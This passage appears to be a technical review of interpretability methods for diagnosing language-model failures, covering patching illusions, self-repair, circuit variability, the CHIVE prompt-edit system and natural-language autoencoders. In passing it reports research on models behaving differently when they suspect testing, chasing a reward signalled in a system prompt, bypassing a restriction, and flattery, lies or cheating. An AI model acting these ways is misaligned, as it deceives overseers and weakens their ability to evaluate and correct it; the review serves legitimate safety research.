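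Testing on held-out inputs doesn't catch the problem either, since the researchers' results came from names, places and sentence templates not used in training. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so the effect doesn't depend on anything the layer has learned. They recommend looking for directions in the residual stream, which carries everything the model has computed so far for a token, and checking more than the effect on the answer.

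The team that developed DAS disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They argue that a genuine direction will often have an unused part too, because the activations that real inputs produce needn't line up with what later layers use. If so, the check could reject a real cause.

Wu and colleagues' example is a tiny network that Makelov and colleagues had used. It turns an input x into the activations (x, 0, x) and outputs the third activation plus twice the second, so the output equals x and the third activation carries the signal. Patching the third activation from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 gives 5, as it should. When Wu and colleagues removed the part of the third activation's direction that doesn't affect the output, the same patch gave only 1.8.

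That result depends on whether the direction is restored to its original length after part of it is removed. Makelov and colleagues restore the length before patching. Wu and colleagues did not, and say in a footnote that doing so would make the loss larger. But with the length restored, the arithmetic gives 5, so the real cause passes the check. A misleading direction passes too, because this network's output is a single number and only one direction affects it. This tiny network therefore can't show whether the check works. GPT-2 is a better test, and there the check gave very different results for the two trained directions.

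Wu and colleagues also question whether the neuron-layer direction had much effect. It changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that if the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model's preference for it halves but its answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that circuits often combine several contributions, so three such components together could change the answer.

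The dispute has limited relevance to failure diagnosis, because both teams would reject a diagnosis that blamed the neuron layer. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, got similar numbers, and concluded that this layer carries hardly any information about the order of the names. But a researcher who trains a direction to correct a model's errors, and checks only whether the errors go away, could easily blame a layer like this one. Im and colleagues limited this risk in their study of users' suggestions by using trained edits only to decide where to look, and then patching the unedited model.

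### Ablations that hide a cause

Ablation can miss a real cause, because later layers sometimes make up for what it removes. Researchers call this self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* measured it by ablating each layer in turn in a 7-billion-parameter model, on 1,209 prompts about facts. In the examples it shows, one later attention layer made up for much of what was removed, while the other attention layers hardly changed.

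Ablation can also produce what looks like self-repair when no backup component has taken over. Suppose one component raises an answer's score by 1, and a later component responds by lowering it by 0.7. Ablating the first component also removes the response, so the score falls by only 0.3, less than a third of the first component's direct contribution. *The Hydra Effect* found this pattern in the later neuron layers, which often reduce the model's confidence in its top answer.

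In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied single attention heads on ordinary text in several families of models. They measured self-repair as the change in the right answer's score minus the change in the head's direct contribution to it. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up for the other 0.3.

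The amount of repair varied widely from token to token, even for the same head, and some ablations improved the model's prediction. Researchers therefore can't correct for self-repair by assuming it always hides a fixed share of the effect, such as 70%. Rushing and Nanda think this is a limited problem for finding circuits, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and still stand out after partial repair. This is less reassuring for someone explaining one particular error, since the repair on that prompt may be much larger than average.

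An ablation that leaves an error in place is therefore weak evidence against a diagnosis. In the invented example of the misread prices, the researchers could have measured the date feature's direct contribution to the wrong answers if ablating it had fixed nothing. If that contribution had been large, they could have looked for components that became more active after the ablation and ablated those too. One of the agents in Khan and colleagues' study identified a backup head this way.

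### Activations outside their normal range

Some self-repair is a side effect of the ablation. Before a language model computes its output, it divides the activations by their overall size. Removing a component usually reduces this size, so the division scales up everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average.

The effect is strongest when researchers set a component to zero. Zeroing one head in a small model led to this scaling on all of the tokens where the head mattered most. Replacing the head's output with an average did so on 98.75% of them, and using its output from unrelated text did so on 90.66%. Zeroing another head sometimes raised the right answer's score even though the head had been supporting that answer. An ablation could similarly fix an error that the ablated component didn't cause.

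Rushing and Nanda suggest three precautions: avoid setting components to zero, hold the scaling fixed during the ablation, or change only what one component passes to another. For a similar reason, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses activations from real inputs, so that a component takes only values it could actually have.

Even when the prompts are real, copying part of a layer can create a combination of activations that no input produces. In the example with a and b, neither the prompts nor any mixture of their outputs at that layer would ordinarily give b a value of 1. Researchers can check for this by comparing the patched activations with those from a large sample of ordinary prompts.

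This concern applies to the test of the Bible-verse diagnosis, which set 500 neurons to zero at a time. The random neurons used for comparison were mostly inactive, so they were a weak control for this concern. Repeating the test with neurons set to their average values would show whether the improvement depends on using zeros.

### Where a fault lies and where a fix works

Fixing an error by changing one layer doesn't show that the error arose there, as research on editing facts illustrates. A method called ROME, from 2022, uses a form of patching to find the layer where a model stores a fact, then slightly changes that layer's weights to replace the fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues found that such edits also work in layers where the fact is supposedly not stored, a surprising result that Makelov and colleagues discuss.

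The misleading directions may explain this. Makelov and colleagues compared ROME's edits to GPT-2 XL with changes to activations along a single direction, and found them very similar in layers 20 to 35. When they removed the part of each direction that later layers can't use, the changes to activations almost completely stopped working, scoring below 0.001 on a scale where 1 means the model is certain of the new fact. So a ROME edit can create a new route to the desired answer, whether or not the edited layer was part of the old one.

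The researchers don't count this against ROME, since the purpose of an edit is to change the model. The mistake is to treat the edit's success as evidence of where the fact was stored. A matched control for a failure diagnosis would be an edit of the same size in a layer not identified as the source of the error. If that also fixes the error, the original fix provides little evidence of the error's location.

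Another useful check is whether the fix has the expected consequences. Makelov and colleagues cite work showing that editing a fact often fails to change related facts, and Joshi and colleagues cite edits that stop working when someone rewords the question. A repair that works only for the original wording probably hasn't addressed the cause of the failure.

Conversely, knowing where an error arises doesn't guarantee a way to repair it. In Han and colleagues' study of reworded maths problems, patching corrected most of Llama's failures, but steering corrected few.

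### Different circuits for the same behaviour

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that the differences between a circuit extracted from prompts a model gets right and one extracted from prompts it gets wrong can be meaningless. Researchers who blame the failure on the connections that differ may therefore be wrong.

They used a simple copying task in which the model should answer D after a sequence like "A B C D … A B C". They sorted tokens into four groups, from rare to common in the training data, and added a fifth group drawn from the whole range. They then ran a standard circuit-finding algorithm three times on each group in five models of different sizes, which gave 75 circuits.

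The circuits for rare tokens were larger and had different connections, but this did not show that the models had a special mechanism for rare tokens. Connections that the algorithm found for only one group also helped with the others. A core that most groups shared achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Even repeated runs on the same group gave different circuits. The algorithm removes connections one at a time, and when several routes do the same job, small differences in the input can determine which one it keeps.

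Finding no difference would mean little if the tests couldn't detect one. The researchers therefore trained small models to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue in the prompt. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the rules used different components, and the tests correctly showed that the circuits differed in structure and function. On the copying task, the tests could still have missed advantages smaller than about one to three percentage points.

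A lenient test can also make a circuit look more accurate than it is. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in a circuit, including those the circuit-finding algorithm did not select. This has raised circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected connections.

Before attributing a failure to a difference between two circuits, researchers should repeat the circuit search several times on each set of prompts. The circuits found on failing and successful prompts should differ more than those found in repeated searches on the same prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend keeping only the connections that most runs select. Researchers should also test each circuit on the other set of prompts. If the circuit from the failing prompts does equally well on the successful ones, the structural difference doesn't explain the failure.

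Circuits that look different but do the same computation are a fairly mild problem, because the explanation of the behaviour can still be right. Conflicting explanations are a worse problem. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite an exhaustive search of toy models by Méloux and colleagues (2025), who found several circuits, and several interpretations of what the circuits compute, that all met the usual criteria. Choosing between those interpretations requires a test on which their predictions differ, rather than another run of the same search.

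### Labels and edits that mix two properties

An intervention can target the right component and still support the wrong explanation if the component is mislabeled. Huang and colleagues' test of GPT-4's neuron descriptions suggests that wrong labels are common. Good scores on automatic tests don't rule them out. In a study cited by Joshi and colleagues, automatic descriptions scored well even on random structure.

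*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example. A model translating "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish has to choose a gender for the doctor. It chooses the masculine "el", and researchers find a neuron that causes this choice. In the model's training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so the neuron could stand for either "doctor" or "male".

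If the neuron stands for "doctor", the model is inferring gender from profession, which may be an unwanted bias, but if it stands for "male", the neuron expresses the person's gender. Ablating it would remove "el" in either case, so even a successful ablation can't show whether the model is biased. Testing the neuron on sentences about female doctors and men with other jobs could distinguish the two labels.

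A label may also hold in one setting but fail in another. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which researchers studying chat conversations identified a feature for refusing harmful requests, but it did not generalise to ordinary web text. Researchers should therefore test a label in the setting where they plan to use it to explain failures.

Input edits can also change several properties at once. Changing "doctor" to "nurse" changes the profession, the gender people associate with it, and possibly the number of tokens. If the translation changes, any of these could be responsible. In Joshi and colleagues' example, if a text's sentiment and topic always change together, researchers can't learn which of the two a feature represents, however many texts they collect. Studies that generate many edits need a way to filter out such cases.

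An edit can also change what an experiment tests. In the task with Mary and John, replacing a name with a random one tests how the model picks the right name over a random name, not how it chooses between the two names in the sentence.

Changing two properties at once can be useful, though, if rival explanations then predict different answers. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues use this approach for multiple-choice questions. Suppose the original question has options A to D, and another version has options W to Z with the right answer in second place. Researchers copy activations from the second version into the first. If the activations represent the position of the right answer, the model should answer B, the second option in the original question. If they represent its letter, the model should answer X. If both versions used the letters A to D, both explanations would predict B.

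### Published standards and how they differ

In *Towards Falsifiable Interpretability Research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos made an early case for stricter standards. According to Lee and colleagues, Leavitt and Morcos objected that heatmaps and pictures of what activates a component often give researchers intuitions but no claim that an experiment could refute. A failure diagnosis is falsifiable if it predicts which edits will remove the error and which won't.

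Lee and colleagues point out that current claims about features often fall short of this standard. Changing one feature may affect several behaviours, the same change may work on one input and fail on a similar one, and several features may influence the same behaviour. A researcher can use these exceptions to explain away almost any result.

They add two more requirements. A finding should be reproducible across repeated runs and outside the original data, and it should predict behaviour that nobody has tested yet. They argue that if interpretability met all three, it would be a way to evaluate models as well as explain them. Researchers could use it to repair known failures, find bad reasoning behind right answers, and predict new failures. In a small example of the last use, a GPT-2 circuit correctly predicted errors when Mary's name appeared twice.

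Lee and colleagues rate four kinds of method against these requirements, and none meets all three. They judge that SAEs fail on reproducibility and that interpretations based on attention fail on all three. The ratings cover whole families of methods, so they don't measure how well any particular diagnosis has held up.

Joshi and colleagues focus on matching each claim to its evidence. They distinguish three kinds of evidence, and the table illustrates them with a model that refuses harmful requests.

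| Evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| The activations in a layer predict whether the model refuses | The layer contains information about refusal | The layer produces refusals |
| Changing those activations changes how often the model refuses | The layer can affect refusal on the tested prompts | This is the only mechanism, or it will work against new attacks |
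| For one prompt where the model wrongly complied, a certain change would have made it refuse | The change would have prevented this failure | The same change would work on other prompts |

A failure diagnosis usually needs the kind of evidence in the last row, which Joshi and colleagues consider exceptionally hard to get. *The Hydra Effect* is more optimistic about experiments on neural networks in general, because researchers know every parameter and can rerun the model as often as they like. The difficulty is deciding what to hold fixed. If researchers ablate a component and let the later layers respond, a backup component may still produce the error, whereas the error may disappear if they freeze those layers. Both results are correct, but they answer different questions, so researchers should specify which question their diagnosis answers.

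MIB takes a more practical approach and scores methods on shared tasks. It supplies fixed pairs of inputs for patching, so that researchers can't choose pairs that suit their own method, and keeps some test questions private. One part tests how well methods find circuits. It measures the share of the model's performance that a circuit preserves:

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything ablated) ÷ (full model's score − score with everything ablated)

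A value of 1 means the circuit matches the full model. MIB measures this at many circuit sizes and averages the distance from 1, so a method can't do well just because its authors picked a favourable size. On the task with Mary and John, the best methods had an average distance of 0.02 to 0.03 in GPT-2 small, compared with 0.75 for random circuits.

However, a method can preserve performance without finding the right circuit. The benchmark also includes a model that researchers trained to use a known circuit for the same task. Patching every connection separately gave the best result on GPT-2, but on this model it identified the right connections less well than random guessing (0.28 against 0.44, where 1 is perfect). Mueller, Geiger and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, and that testing connections one at a time misses how they work together.

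The other part of MIB tests whether methods can find features that represent a specific concept, such as whether to carry a one in addition. DAS did best overall, while SAE features did no better than single neurons. Most of these tests involve features in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues think DAS is less likely to mislead. More importantly for failure diagnosis, this part leaves out every example the model gets wrong, so a high score is evidence that a method can explain correct answers but doesn't show that it can explain failures. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues mention explaining failures as a possible extension.

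These researchers disagree about how much evidence is enough. Wu and colleagues mainly measure how often an intervention produces the answer an explanation predicts, and they become more confident in the explanation as that share approaches 100%. Makelov and colleagues also want evidence about which components produce the feature and which ones use it, because a patch can produce the right answers through a route the model doesn't normally use.

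In 2025, Nanda and colleagues proposed judging interpretability by its success on well-chosen practical tasks, without requiring a full account of the mechanism. Joshi and colleagues object that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test and fail in real use. Their example is probes built on SAE features, which can work well on the original data and fail when the data changes.

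Both positions are reasonable for different purposes. Someone who only wants to suppress an error can accept any intervention that keeps working on new inputs and does no other damage. A failure diagnosis also says why the error happened, so it has to do better than other explanations of the same result. These checks cover most of the problems above:

- State the prediction first, including which results would count against the diagnosis. Otherwise it is too easy to explain an unexpected result afterwards, as with the noodles that had only a weak effect on the "frying pan" answer.
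- Use matched controls. For a trained direction, these include patching the whole component and removing the part that later layers can't use. For a change to a layer's weights, make the same kind of change in another layer.
- Test on held-out inputs, including reworded prompts and other formats. Report the results for individual prompts as well as the average, because self-repair varies so much.
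- Test in both directions, by removing the supposed cause from prompts that fail and adding it to prompts that succeed. If removing it does nothing, look for backups before rejecting the diagnosis.
- Test rival hypotheses on inputs where they predict different results. For the decimals error, one rival is that the Bible-verse neurons merely distract the model from the comparison.

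## Prompt edits on failures found in real conversations

Karvonen and colleagues studied failures from real conversations, whereas most of the language model errors discussed so far came from tasks chosen because they were easy to control. They built a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), in which a language model looks for odd behaviour in another model's responses, proposes causes and tests them by editing the prompt. CHIVE measures the effect of each edit. The researchers used these measurements to test whether three tools for reading a model's activations helped to predict which edits would work, and found that none did.

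### How CHIVE investigates a behaviour

Each investigation has four steps:

1. Run the model under study 30 times on a prompt. The prompts come mostly from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and about 9% involve system prompts or tools.
2. Have Claude Opus 4.6 read the 30 responses and look for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes/no question that decides whether a response shows the behaviour.
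3. Have an agent propose causes and test them in about 10 to 15 experiments. For each one, the agent edits the prompt and collects 30 new responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers the yes/no question for every response.
4. Have a judge score from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. Keep the investigation if the average of five scores is at least 8.

The yes/no question stays the same throughout, so the agent can't redefine the error to suit its results. The judge is a weaker safeguard because it is the same model as the agent and may miss the same errors. One investigation costs about $1.90 in Claude fees.

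Some of the behaviours are odd choices rather than errors. One model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt included the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When "I love being accepted" replaced that phrase, the story stayed a comedy.

The random-number function that Gemma-3-27B misread came from one of these investigations. The function multiplies a random fraction by the parameter max, rounds down and adds the parameter min, so with max = 10 and min = 2 it returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma usually worked through these steps correctly but then concluded that the numbers run from 2 to 9. The agent's report lists nine edits.

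| Edit to the prompt | Wrong answers | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | |
| Rename max and min to a and b | 3% | −83 |
| Rename only min, to offset | 7% | −80 |
| Rename both, to multiplier and offset | 10% | −77 |
| Rename only max, to a | 17% | −70 |
| Rename both, to range and offset | 20% | −67 |
| Ask the model to find bugs | 43% | −43 |
| Rename both, to upper and lower | 57% | −30 |
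| Add a comment explaining what the parameters do | 73% | −13 |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% | +7 |

In the table, either name alone causes few errors, so the model seems to go wrong mainly when both appear. This explanation is more precise than "the names are misleading", and it is close to the AND gate that Heimersheim and Nanda describe. It also fits the lower error rate with "upper" and "lower", if those names suggest a range less strongly.

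The agent was less careful with a rival hypothesis, that the model noticed the bug and avoided mentioning it to be helpful. It marked this as refuted because 43% of answers were still wrong when the prompt asked for bugs. But that edit halved the error rate. Asking for bugs may just make the model check its arithmetic, so the result doesn't show that the model was being tactful. Still, the effect is too large to count as a refutation. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the agent's explanations to be partly wrong, so they treat only the measured rates as ground truth.

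### Sampling error and the size of a real effect

To build a test from these investigations, the researchers turned experiments into claims that a certain edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was 50 points or more, and as false if it was 15 or less. They left out claims with changes in between, which in the table above would exclude "upper" and "lower" and the request to find bugs.

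The gap allows for chance. If an error occurs half the time, the rate measured in 30 responses will typically be off by about 9 points, because √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 30) ≈ 0.091. A before-and-after comparison combines the uncertainty from both batches, which gives √(0.091² + 0.091²) ≈ 0.13, or 13 points. An edit with no effect would therefore appear to change the rate by more than 15 points about a quarter of the time, but by 50 points or more less than once in 5,000 comparisons. The uncertainty is smaller for rates near 0% or 100%. At 90%, the uncertainty in the comparison is about 8 points.

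A true label is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance. False labels are less reliable, because an edit that lowers the underlying rate from 65% to 35% still has about an 11% chance of producing a measured change of 15 points or less and being counted as ineffective.

Every comparison in an investigation also uses the same 30 original responses. If the error was unusually common in that batch, all edits that reduce the error will look more effective than they are. The screening step makes this more likely because it selects behaviours that are common in those responses.

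The thresholds also exclude rarer failures. Removing an error that occurs in 40% of responses changes the rate by only 40 points, which is not enough for a claim to count as true. The test therefore gives little information about failures that happen once in a hundred conversations, which would take far more than 30 responses to study.

### Repeating the edits

The researchers filtered the claims in three ways:

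- A judge model rated how concrete the proposed cause was. This removed explanations like "when several elements are present in the story, the model tends to pick this name", and was by far the strictest filter.
- An agent repeated the experiment from a description of the edit, such as "change the athlete to a musician". About 90% of the results reproduced.
- A judge model looked for edits that changed more than one thing. About 90% had changed only one.

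For Gemma, these filters and a step that balanced true and false claims reduced 4,433 claims to 1,294.

Repeating an edit from its description is a stricter check than rerunning the same prompt, because it tests whether the proposed cause matters rather than whether one exact wording does. But the 90% rate includes edits that had no effect. Those results may be easier to reproduce, so the rate for effective edits could be lower.

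### Why CHIVE gives no survival rate

The share of true claims doesn't measure how often the agent's hypotheses were right. From each investigation, Claude Opus 4.8 picked up to two experiments that were informative about the cause and up to two that refuted a plausible alternative, so about half the claims are true by design. Before filtering, the share was between 47% and 53%.

The paper reports no survival rate either. Someone could calculate one from the released investigation records, but they would have to decide whether to count edits or hypotheses, because several edits often test the same hypothesis. In Gemma's case, five of the nine edits changed the error rate by at least 50 points, but all five renamed the parameters. The agent reported two supported hypotheses and three refuted ones. A fair count would also need to include the investigations that scored below 8, where wrong explanations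 are most likely.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) ran CHIVE on another model, Qwen3.6-27B, to produce training data. In 1,608 of its 4,520 training questions (36%), the behaviour appeared in none of ten responses to the edited prompt. This figure is only a hint, not a survival rate, because the edits came from investigations that a judge had approved, and the researchers had chosen some of them for having either a large effect or almost none.

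### Three ways to read activations

The test of internal readings is based on counterfactual simulatability, which Chen, Zhong and colleagues set out in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023). A good explanation of a model's behaviour should help someone predict what the model will do when the input changes. For example, someone who knows that the parameter names mislead Gemma should predict that renaming them will help and that removing the rest of the script won't.

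Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a claim about an edit, and asked for the probability that the claim was true. They then repeated this with a tool for reading the model's activations, which Opus could use up to five times per claim. If the tool's output helps to explain the behaviour, the predictions should improve. They tried three tools:

- An SAE readout lists the 15 most active features at each chosen token, with their labels.
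- An activation oracle is a language model that researchers have trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as "Does the model think it is being tested?"
- A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) writes a free description of an activation without being asked a specific question.

NLAs are the newest of these. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. One copy turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. Anthropic explains the reason for this roundabout method: nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can check a description of it directly. The researchers score the pair by the fraction of variance explained:

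FVE = 1 − (average squared reconstruction error ÷ variance of the activations)

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means it is perfect. The NLAs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A description can score highly and still be false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA descriptions often contain false claims about the model's input text. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description included a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than specific details, and when they recurred at neighbouring tokens.

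Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this problem is built into the method, because a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while wrongly describing what the activation does. An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supports this. Deleting false claims from the descriptions made the reconstructions worse by a larger amount when the claims were related to the text than when they were unrelated. So a false statement on the right subject can still help the second copy rebuild the activation.

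Better training may reduce false claims. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trained NLAs to describe the range of activations that fit a description instead of a single one. This slowed the growth of false claims during training and kept the descriptions as useful as before. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, so its growth may depend on the model or on how false claims are measured.

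### The readings did not improve predictions

The researchers scored the predictions by AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the results for the 1,294 claims about Gemma, including repeats with two other predictors.

| What the predictor had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
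|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Conversation and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Conversation and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Conversation and SAE readout | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two of them made Gemini's considerably worse. Varying how often Opus could use a tool and how many tokens it could inspect changed AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, all within the range expected from chance. Having Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the instructions for each tool didn't help either. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B, with or without written reasoning, and for the unfiltered claims.

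Opus did use the NLA's readings. They changed its yes-or-no prediction for 16% of the claims where the edit worked and 10% of those where it didn't, and more than four in five of these changes were towards "no effect". Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on effective edits and rose from 74% to 81% on ineffective ones. The readings made Opus predict "no effect" more often, but did not make it better at distinguishing effective edits from ineffective ones.

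The descriptions rarely state that the edited part of the prompt caused the behaviour. A judge model searched them and found such a statement for only 3 of 479 effective edits (0.6%). Searching the descriptions of every token, not just the tokens Opus had picked, raised this to 1.2%. Vaguer supporting clues appeared for 47% of effective edits and 30% of ineffective ones, but they mostly repeated what was already visible in the conversation. Adding these clues to the predictions raised AUROC by 0.001.

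In one case from an earlier run, Gemma was asked to write a script for the headline "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected" and invented a story about the actor's secret charity work. Replacing "Crew" with "Fans" removed the charity story. The NLA's description of the word "Crew" mentioned only a 1960s television show. The predictor treated this lack of a clue as evidence that the edit would have no effect, and lowered its probability that the edit would matter from 0.34 to 0.20.

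A misleading NLA description can be worse than none. When a user asked what goals streamers set on the video platform Twitch, Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The NLA's descriptions were about listing famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. Without the NLA, the predictor had identified that the name appeared only in that setting.

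The readings did help in some cases. Gemma described a piece of code, `*&a5`, as a trick to stop a compiler from optimising the program, but it was a side effect of the software that had produced the code. The predictor first assumed that the surrounding code had misled Gemma. The NLA's descriptions repeated the phrase about compilers and never mentioned the surrounding code, which suggested that Gemma had memorised the explanation. The predictor switched to that diagnosis and was right, as Gemma gave the same answer when shown only the snippet.

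### Four causes found with an NLA

People often defend these tools as a way to suggest hypotheses, which researchers can then test by other means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published four cases of this kind, all involving Claude Opus 4.6. Karvonen and colleagues described the behaviour in each case to two older models, without mentioning the cause, and asked for five possible causes. They repeated this ten times per model. The last two columns show how often the published cause was among the first three guesses.

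| Behaviour | Published cause | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers an English prompt in Russian | Training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Reports its own answer, 491, when a tool returns 492 | It had already worked out the answer while reading the question | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Ends the second line of a couplet with "rabbit" | It had planned the rhyme by the end of the first line | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
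| Keeps giving a wrong answer although its working is correct | It had memorised the wrong answer in training | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The older models had finished training before the NLA paper came out, so they couldn't have learned the answers from it. But Lindsey and colleagues had reported the planned rhyme in an earlier Claude model in 2025, and Opus 4.5's training data may have included that report. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which can make it hard to avoid giving hints. A list of guesses also doesn't show which guess is right.

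Even so, the result weakens the case for NLAs as a source of ideas about a single known failure. In two of the four cases, the idea didn't come from the NLA. The planned rhyme was a known finding, and the researchers already suspected that the model had memorised a wrong answer.

The Russian case is the best example of a useful reading. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka", which seemed a likely trigger, appeared in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The descriptions showed only that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker. The researchers themselves suspected faulty training data, and they found some when they looked. Retraining the model without the faulty data would test whether it caused the error.

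The other checks varied in strength. To check the diagnosis of the ignored tool result, the researchers used an attribution graph, in which features for "ends in 91" outweighed features for "ends in 92". The graph is consistent with the NLA, but it is also an estimate. Suppressing the "ends in 91" features would have been a stronger test.

For the couplet, they did intervene by changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrot" to "cheese" throughout the NLA's description, converting the old and new descriptions back into activations, and steering the model by the difference. About half the time, the second line then ended in "mouse" or "house". But the edited description contained the word "mouse", so the steering might only have made that word more likely, whether or not the model had been planning a rhyme.

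A fifth experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while a system prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward. The model usually gave an even number. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and steered by the difference. The model gave odd numbers more often than when they steered in a random direction. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it probably changed how the model represented the reward. But the original behaviour was fragile and didn't recur when they tried it through Anthropic's public service.

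### What the test leaves out

Karvonen and colleagues let the predictors read activations but not change them, because changing them would be close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. The result therefore concerns the stage when someone reads the internals and forms a belief about the cause. It is not evidence against ablation, patching or steering, which come later.

The test also favours people who read the conversation, because every cause in it is something in the prompt that an edit can remove, and most of the behaviours are simple, such as a coding mistake. In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum version of the announcement, co-author Samuel Marks said that the test was fair and had lowered his opinion of the tools, but that he had expected them to be most useful in a different setting. He hopes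 they will be more useful where editing the prompt is impractical. For example, a model might avoid causing harm only because it suspects it is being tested, and it is hard to write a realistic test in which a model could kill someone.

Marks had still thought the tools might help here, because the decisive part of a prompt isn't always obvious. His example is a model that had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its written reasoning mentioned the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it in only 4 of 30. A tool could have revealed that the model was attending to the show's position.

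Another reader asked whether the tools more often mislead the predictor or miss the cause. Most of the changed predictions moved towards "no effect", which suggests that the tools mostly miss the cause. The reader also wondered whether some behaviours are habits learned from training data, such as listing the best item first, and leave little trace of a decision in the activations.

The researchers call their test a proxy. Anyone who can run the model can find out what an edit does without these tools. The tools matter most for questions that no edit can settle, such as what a model believed when it acted. They also do well on models with planted faults, where the fault often shows up as a concept absent from the prompt. But a claim about belief often implies a claim about cause. If a report says that a model bypassed a restriction because it thought this was allowed, readers will assume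 it wouldn't have done so otherwise. In their announcement, Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating such causal claims as only suggestive unless they have been tested by intervention.

A readout can also flag a suspicious conversation among thousands before anyone has noticed a problem. The test doesn't cover this use. The compute required limits it for NLAs, which write about 500 tokens for every activation they describe.

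### Whether activations contain the answer

The tools may have failed because they are poor at reading activations, or because the activations don't contain the information. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) give some evidence for the second explanation in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They gave Qwen3-8B a series of 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the right answer to the first 30 questions and a wrong answer to the last. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading square to see whether the model's answer changed. A judge model then had to tell from a natural language autoencoder's description of the activations whether the square had influenced the answer.

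The judge's score rose during the first fifth of the NLA's training and then stopped improving. Giving the NLA activations from more layers and earlier tokens, and rewarding it for accurate claims, improved most of the other measures but not this one. The researchers suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt. This is plausible, because a model doesn't need to work that out to answer the prompt it has.

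Activations contain information about what the model is about to do. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* tested how well various methods could predict features of Qwen3.6-27B's response, such as how it would begin, from the user's prompt. An activation oracle was right 71% of the time, compared with 48% for GLM-5.3, a larger model that read only the prompt. The oracle had an advantage because it had been trained on a similar task. On the study's main tests of recognising flattery, lies and cheating in finished conversations, the oracle did slightly worse than GLM-5.3, with an average AUROC of 0.796 against 0.828.

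### Training models to predict the effects of edits

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's results as training data. They trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to look at one of their own responses and say whether a given edit would have changed their behaviour. To save money, they measured each rate with 10 responses instead of 30, which raises the sampling error of a before-and-after comparison from 13 to 22 percentage points at a 50% rate. After training, both models did about as well as Opus 4.8 on claims from new investigations.

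The training also helped with a task it hadn't included. The models judged personal disputes after a user had given an opinion, and were then asked whether their answer would have been different without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered yes. After training, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed its answer and 9% of those where it hadn't. The corresponding rates for Opus 4.8 were 67% and 12%.

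Training models to write full explanations worked less well. The researchers tested the explanations for counterfactual simulatability by giving them to five other models and asking those models to predict the effects of edits. The explanations helped the weakest models but made the strongest ones less accurate than when they read the conversation alone. The explanations were confident and specific, but often wrong.

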